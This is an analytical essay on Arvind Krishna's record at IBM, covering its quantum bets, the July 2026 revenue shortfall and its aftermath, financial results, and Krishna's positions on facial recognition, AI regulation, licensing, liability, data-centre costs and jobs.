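Krishna's longest-term bet is on quantum computers. They store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and they should need far fewer steps than ordinary computers for certain problems, such as simulating molecules. But qubits constantly make errors. A fault-tolerant machine would spread each piece of information over many qubits and correct errors faster than they accumulate, using quantum codes related to the classical ones Krishna studied for his master's thesis. IBM plans to deliver a large fault-tolerant machine by 2029.

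In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* (2026), Krishna promised more than $10 billion for quantum computing over five years, including research, factories and acquisitions. That is about $2 billion a year, or roughly a seventh of IBM's free cash flow in 2025. Separately, IBM and the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent in May 2026, which is not a final contract, to build a quantum chip factory called Anderon. The government would provide $1 billion from the CHIPS programme, its subsidy scheme for chip-making, and IBM would put in another $1 billion in cash.

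Krishna also visited the White House that summer. A photograph in Nusca (2026) shows him in the Oval Office on June 22 as President Trump signed an executive order. He returned two weeks later for a Rose Garden event.

The results so far are technical. In October 2026 Krishna cited three demonstrations of "quantum advantage", in which a quantum computer beats ordinary ones at some task. IBM carried them out on its hardware with the University of Chicago and two companies. Such claims take time to confirm, because somebody may later find a better method for ordinary computers. IBM's researchers made that objection when Google announced a similar result in 2019. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has picked IBM for the third stage of a programme that tests whether companies' designs for useful quantum computers will work. This is better evidence than IBM's demonstrations, since the agency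 has no reason to favour the company.

Quantum computing is still a tiny business. By October 2026, IBM had signed 16 quantum deals that year with companies including AT&T and General Motors. It does not publish its quantum revenue.

### The July 2026 warning

On July 14, 2026, eight days before IBM was due to report second-quarter results, Krishna published a letter to investors with preliminary figures. Revenue was $17.2 billion, up 1%, compared with growth of 9.5% in the first quarter. Wall Street had expected $17.9 billion, according to Nusca.

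Most of the shortfall came from mainframes. Sales of these machines jump when IBM brings out a new model and fall back about a year later. The latest, the z17, had gone on sale in June 2025, so Krishna had told investors to expect infrastructure revenue to dip by a few percent. It fell by 7%, and mainframe revenue fell by 42%. Sales of mainframe software also fell, because customers often buy hardware and software in one large contract. Revenue from Transaction Processing, which includes much of this software, fell by 8%.

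Krishna said that in the last weeks of June, customers had rushed to buy servers, storage and memory before prices went up, and had taken the money from other projects. New worries about cybersecurity had also "distracted" them. But he accepted that IBM was partly to blame: "We did not adapt and move quickly enough." Dozens of large deals had failed to close on time.

The shares fell by 25% that day. Sataua (2026), in *‘We did not adapt and move quickly enough’*, calls it the worst single-day fall in IBM's 115-year history, while Axios, in *This "will rattle many"* (2026), reports the worst showing during a trading day since at least 1968. IBM lost nearly $70 billion of market value over a revenue shortfall of about $700 million, which makes sense only if investors thought the problem would last. Axios likewise read it as a sign that companies were moving their budgets from conventional software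 to AI and data centres.

Krishna's account of the rush for hardware is well supported. IBM benefited from the rush, as revenue from its other servers and its storage products rose by a record 37%. Analysts whom Sataua interviewed described the same squeeze on budgets but disagreed about what it meant for IBM. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research thought it unusual for customers to put off mainframe upgrades at all, since the machines do critical work, and took the delays as a sign of how strongly AI was drawing money away. Shay Boloor of Futurum blamed IBM's execution as well as the market. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy expected a recovery because customers cannot do without IBM's technology for long.

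The 42% fall also looks less alarming because mainframe revenue had risen 70% a year earlier, in the z17's launch quarter. Together, the two changes left mainframe revenue about 1% below its level in the second quarter of 2024. The z17 was still selling nearly 30% better than its predecessor had at the same stage.

On the July 22 call, Krishna told analysts that "this was deferral and not destruction", as Millward reported. A third of the largest delayed deals had already closed. He said he would normally expect two-thirds to three-quarters of such deals to close within six months, and called the early signs "not yet full evidence, but a good indication". IBM nevertheless cut its forecast for full-year revenue growth from more than 5% to 4–5%, and for software growth from at least 10% to 6–8%. The shares were at about $206, about 29% lower than before the letter.

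The security scare also created a business opportunity for IBM. After Anthropic introduced Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software, IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, a service that supplies repairs for open-source programs. Krishna described it as a $5 billion commitment, and large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citi signed up early. A subscription costs $1 million a year, so IBM would need about 700 customers for a year of subscriptions to equal its shortfall in one quarter.

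The third-quarter results, published on October 21, mostly supported what Krishna had said about the delayed deals. About two-thirds of them had closed, according to FinancialContent's *IBM (IBM) stock trades down, here is why* (2026). That was the low end of his normal range, reached in half the time. Transaction Processing went from an 8% fall to a 9% rise. Total revenue grew by 5% to $17.1 billion, about $300 million more than analysts had forecast. Mainframe revenue fell by another 20%, but the comparison was with a quarter in which it had grown by about 60%.

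The third-quarter results don't show how fast IBM will grow without the deals delayed from the second quarter, which supplied some of the growth. Confluent probably supplied about half of the growth in software. IBM (2026) kept its full-year growth forecast at 4 to 5%, which implies growth of only about 2 to 5% in the fourth quarter. The shares fell again the next morning. Krishna would not give a forecast for 2027, but said that Red Hat's bookings were growing at a rate in the high teens and that such growth usually turns into revenue.

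### IBM's results and the market

The table gives IBM's reported figures for Krishna's first year, the last full year and the latest quarter. Free cash flow is the cash left from running the business after spending on equipment and software, not counting loans to customers.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $73.6 billion ($55.2 billion without Kyndryl) | $67.5 billion | $17.1 billion |
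| Free cash flow | $10.8 billion (with Kyndryl) | $14.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Share price soon after the period ended | about $124 | about $291 | $246.50 |

Cash flow is the strongest part of Krishna's record. IBM generated over a third more cash in 2025 than in 2020, even though it no longer had the services business. In October 2026 it raised its forecast for that year's increase in cash flow to more than $1 billion. Its operating profit margin before tax rose slightly even in the bad second quarter.

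In the first nine months of 2026, IBM paid $11.4 billion for acquisitions and nearly $5 billion in dividends, while its free cash flow was $7.8 billion. Its debt was $63.8 billion at the end of September, slightly more than when Krishna took over, though some of that debt finances loans to customers. Acquisitions have been central to IBM's growth under Krishna, and if sales of its own products don't grow faster, it will have to keep finding good companies to buy at reasonable prices.

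How well shareholders have done depends heavily on the starting date. IBM's shares rose about 115%, from a close of about $115 on April 6, 2020, Krishna's first day, to $246.50 on October 22, 2026. Over the same period the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 190%, to the 7,768 shown in 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM beats Q3 2026 estimates as Software drives revenue to $17.1 billion* (2026). IBM pays larger dividends than most companies in the index, and its shareholders also received the Kyndryl shares, but counting both only narrows the gap.

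IBM looks better over five years, though how much better depends on the starting date. FinancialContent calculates that $1,000 of its shares bought in October 2021 had become $1,927, a gain of about 93%, while the index rose by about 71%. That period begins just after disappointing results cut IBM's share price by almost 10% in a day. Measured from two days earlier, the shares gained about 74%, roughly the same as the market before dividends and somewhat more with dividends included.

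## Public positions on AI

Krishna stated some of IBM's best-known positions on AI himself, in signed documents or spoken remarks. IBM's policy staff wrote others, and the most important of these dates from before he became chief executive.

### Facial recognition

On June 8, 2020, two months into the job, Krishna wrote to five Democratic members of Congress, including then-Senator Kamala Harris. George Floyd had died two weeks earlier under the knee of a Minneapolis policeman. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter, much of which is about police misconduct and job training. It made news because Krishna wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He added that IBM opposed the use of any such technology, including other companies', for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. He called for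 "a national dialogue" on whether and how the police should use it, but not for a ban.

The withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. IBM would keep supporting existing customers, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Krishna did not define "general purpose", and Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* notes that an IBM policy paper used the term without defining it either. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police within days. Their promises were easier to check than IBM's because both companies specified the customer.

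IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, an earlier post arguing against blanket bans, distinguishes one-to-one matching, which compares a face with a single stored profile, as when unlocking a phone, from one-to-many matching, which searches a whole database of faces. In September 2020, IBM asked the US government to limit exports of one-to-many systems, the type most open to abuse (Shepardson, 2020, *IBM says U.S. should adopt new export controls on facial recognition systems*).

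In June 2023 IBM won a British contract that includes one-to-many matching. The Home Office (2023), the interior ministry, valued it at £54.7 million over up to eight years. IBM was to run a platform that would begin with fingerprint searches for the police and later add face matching, first for immigration records and, in the fifth and last stage, for the police. Mark Wilding, working with The Verge, revealed the contract in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, which quoted campaigners from Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK who called it a betrayal of the 2020 letter. IBM denied this, and its spokesman said the platform looks for suspects in a database and cannot take in video, which scanning a crowd would normally require.

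IBM has a decent case on the wording. A system built for one ministry is not obviously "general purpose", and the Home Office's notice describes hosting and integrating the matching software, which another company may have written. But IBM had called one-to-many matching the riskiest kind, and few people who read Krishna's letter in 2020 would have expected the company to help the police search faces three years later. The contract is worth less than £7 million a year, so IBM put a prominent promise in doubt for very little money. TechSpot noticed that the letter had already disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022, for reasons that are unclear.

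### Precision regulation

IBM uses the term "precision regulation" for rules that depend on the risk of a particular use of AI, not on the technology itself. IBM published the idea in January 2020, when Ginni Rometty was still chief executive. Fortune (2020) described the aim as rules stricter than the industry might write for itself but looser than governments might impose.

IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc of its policy office, sets out five duties for companies. A company should put a named official in charge of AI ethics, assess the risk of each use, tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain important decisions, and test for bias. How much work each duty involves depends on how much harm the system could do, how automated it is, and how heavily people rely on it.

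Suppose a restaurant guide uses a language model to recommend places to eat, and a bank uses the same model to help decide who gets a loan. The guide would need only a quick assessment and perhaps a notice that customers are talking to a machine. The bank would have to keep a detailed risk assessment that auditors could inspect, test for bias before and after launch, and be able to explain to a rejected applicant how the system reached its conclusion.

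Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, used much the same pair of examples before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane, and said the wrench is not the reason the rules for desks and airplanes differ. A year later, according to Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President*, she said that algorithms for credit and for restaurant tips are "not fundamentally different".

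"If the consequence is massive, I would be a little cautious," Krishna said in 2023, as Millward reported in *IBM Think 2023*. In a May 2026 Fox Business interview, quoted in JBizNews' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he praised banking regulators for regulating what banks do with AI rather than treating it as a separate technology.

The approach works well for banks and employers, which regulators already supervise, but much less well for criminals, who won't file risk assessments. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach in time. Montgomery did want developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data, a requirement not tied to any particular use. But she called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications.

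### Licensing and liability

By September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an independent oversight body and a "licensing regime" for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development", according to IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*. Under model licensing, a company would need the government's permission before developing or releasing certain models. On September 13, Krishna joined other chief executives at a closed-door forum to advise senators.

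Krishna argued against AI licences in an article that newspapers ran the following month, including the Philippine Inquirer, which titled it *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*. He wrote that licences would raise costs, put small companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and "cement the market power of a few players". He cited computer chips as a precedent, since the United States has never licensed their invention and has only regulated when, where and how people use them.

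That precedent is weaker than it looks. When Krishna wrote, the United States already required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it used performance to decide which chips needed one. IBM's own request for export controls on facial recognition also depended partly on what a system could do. Krishna could fairly answer that export rules restrict sales and do not restrict inventors.

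Microsoft took the other side. Its president, Brad Smith, called the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "a strong and positive step" in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, published as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). At the hearing, Smith backed licences for "advanced AI in high-risk scenarios", following the "civil aviation model of industry standards, national regulation and international coordination", according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company Nvidia, said, "Regulate models which have high consequences if they go awry." He said that a model for medical procedures should need a licence, but one that sets an apartment's temperature should not.

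The aviation comparison is the best argument for licensing. Regulators inspect an airliner before it carries passengers, whereas a court can only award damages after a crash. If an AI system could do more damage than its developer could pay for, the threat of a lawsuit will not make the developer careful enough.

Krishna proposed instead that developers be liable for flaws in their AI systems, and that companies deploying those systems be liable for how they use them. An employer, for example, could not escape a discrimination case by blaming its software. He warned Congress against repeating Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In POLITICO's *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* (2023), he said that two thousand years of economic history show that liability makes people more accountable, and admitted that this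 view "doesn't probably make me very popular". He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce liability.

On liability, Krishna went further than IBM had in 2020, when Hagemann and Leclerc suggested various levels of "safe harbor" protection for companies that follow recognized standards. Krishna opposed a broad shield that applies "irrespective of reasonable care". The two positions are compatible, since a company that meets good standards has presumably taken care, but the earlier one emphasized limiting companies' liability and Krishna's emphasized keeping them liable.

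Liability also creates a problem for the small developers Krishna wanted to protect. Those who give a model away cannot control what others do with it, and one lawsuit could cost them far more than a licence. If Congress exempted them, it would grant some of the immunity he objected to.

IBM and the supporters of licensing disagreed less than their slogans suggest. The licence for medical AI that Dally described regulates a use, and precision regulation already includes strict rules for dangerous uses. The hard case is a general model that could be dangerous whatever its developer intends. Only a few rich companies can train the most capable models, so a licence limited to those models would hardly affect small developers. Krishna's objection is stronger if the threshold for needing a licence is low, or if regulators refuse licences to any model that the public can download.

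IBM stood to gain from Krishna's position because it gives away its Granite models, sells open-source software through Red Hat, and mostly serves businesses. Krishna acknowledged to POLITICO that IBM's own legal risk would be limited, because its customers have financial reasons to obey the law, while anyone can use ChatGPT. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner and could easily have afforded a licence, so self-interest doesn't show which side was right. That September, IBM also accepted some liability by promising to protect business customers against copyright claims over its generative AI. Its interest in open models has become less clear-cut, because in August 2026 it agreed to build OpenAI's models into its consulting work, according to IBM's *Artificial intelligence press releases*.

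### From Congress to the White House

In 2023 Krishna urged Congress to pass "smart regulation now", but by October 2025 he wanted less regulation. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), he still favoured a federal law, but mainly regretted that Senator Ted Cruz had failed to stop the states from passing their own. Asked what the federal government should require, he named existing laws, such as those against mail fraud and the abuse of consumers.

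President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after postponing it, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
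2. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A separate clause rules out using this section to create compulsory licensing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order otherwise barely changed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls it "nearly identical" to the leaked draft.

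Krishna welcomed the order the same day in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026) and stressed the security of open-source software. At an Axios event on June 3, he said it hit the "Goldilocks spot", with "light guardrails" that let the government step in when it has evidence that something may be too dangerous, according to CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*. On how voluntary the order was, he said it is "really hard to say no" to the president and that federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that did not cooperate, according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*.

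The order contains no such penalty. But if agencies did behave as Krishna described, a company that sells to the government would need its goodwill before releasing a powerful model, which is not far from needing the licences he opposed. The order also selects models by what they can do, before anyone has put them to a particular use, so his support for it departs from precision regulation. That departure is sensible because rules about uses do little to stop hackers.

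Krishna had also supported President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He has thus backed both compulsory and voluntary early government scrutiny. IBM had reason to stay on good terms with both administrations, so his support is weak evidence of what rules he would write himself. In June 2026, the company was expecting $1 billion from the Trump administration for its quantum chip factory.

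At the end of September 2026, six companies signed another voluntary agreement with Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. IBM did not sign and seems to have taken no public position on the agreement. It probably does not object in principle, since it signed a White House safety pledge in 2023 and had itself proposed ethics officers and auditable risk assessments.

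### Data centres and general AI

Krishna's most quoted forecast comes from a December 2025 interview with Nilay Patel on The Verge's *Decoder* podcast. Futurism's *Math Is Not Mathing* recounts that Patel asked whether sales to businesses could justify what companies were spending to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

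Krishna estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion. According to Fortune (2025), he put the bill for one company planning 20 to 30 gigawatts at $1.5 trillion, slightly below the $1.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion that his own price implies. The industry's announced plans came to roughly 100 gigawatts, or $8 trillion. Williams reports in *IBM's Krishna* that Krishna concluded the owners would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to service that capital, which implies a 10% annual cost of capital.

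The $800 billion does not repay any of the $8 trillion. Krishna said the equipment has to earn back its cost within five years because it then needs replacing. Repaying $8 trillion over five years would take about $2.1 trillion a year at 10% interest, or about $1.8 trillion at 5%. If the equipment lasted eight years, repayment at 10% would take about $1.5 trillion a year. The lifetime of the chips therefore matters at least as much as the interest rate. None of these figures include electricity or staff.

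The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that companies will build 100 gigawatts. According to Goldman Sachs estimates cited by Fortune, all the world's data centres came to about 55 gigawatts in 2025, and AI accounted for 14% of that, or just under 8 gigawatts. The announced plans would increase AI's capacity about 13-fold. Companies can cancel or delay projects if the revenue does not come, and chips may get cheaper for the work they do. Krishna's calculation is a good reason to doubt that every announced project will be profitable, but it doesn't show that the projects companies do build will lose money. Krishna denied that AI was a bubble.

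In the same interview, he put the chance that current technology leads to AGI at between 0 and 1%. He thought AGI would require something beyond today's large language models.

That number looks too low now. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is not AGI, and Krishna could say that some of the methods behind it are new. But such progress would be more likely if current methods were going to lead to AGI. If it were ten times as likely, to pick a number for illustration, someone who started at 1% should now be at about 9%. Someone who started at 0% could never change their mind, which is a good reason to leave zero out of the range.

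Krishna's record on AI spending since then is also mixed. In the letter announcing IBM's poor second quarter of 2026, he admitted that "we did not anticipate the magnitude" of customers' shift towards AI hardware, Axios reported. The shift shows that demand was strong, but it does not show that this demand will produce $800 billion of profit.

### Jobs

Krishna drew criticism in 2023 for suggesting that AI could take over many back-office tasks. That October he told a Fortune conference that "the first thing you can automate is a repetitive, white-collar job" but said AI would create far more jobs than it eliminated. Confino (2023) reports that he did not plan to cut IBM's own workforce and said of employees, "I'll get more." Two years later he told Axios he was confident AI would have a net benefit for jobs and productivity at IBM.

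The best evidence in his favour is that IBM tripled its hiring of recent graduates in 2026, according to CEOInterviews. This is notable because many people expect AI to replace junior staff first. Krishna says IBM did so because AI tools make new employees productive sooner, which gives the company a cost advantage.

IBM could hire more graduates and still employ fewer people overall. If AI lets each employee do 25% more, IBM needs 20% fewer people for the same work, and its workforce grows only if the work grows by more than 25%. IBM expects revenue to rise by 4 to 5% in 2026, partly through acquisitions that bring their own staff. If AI raises revenue per employee faster than that, its workforce will shrink.
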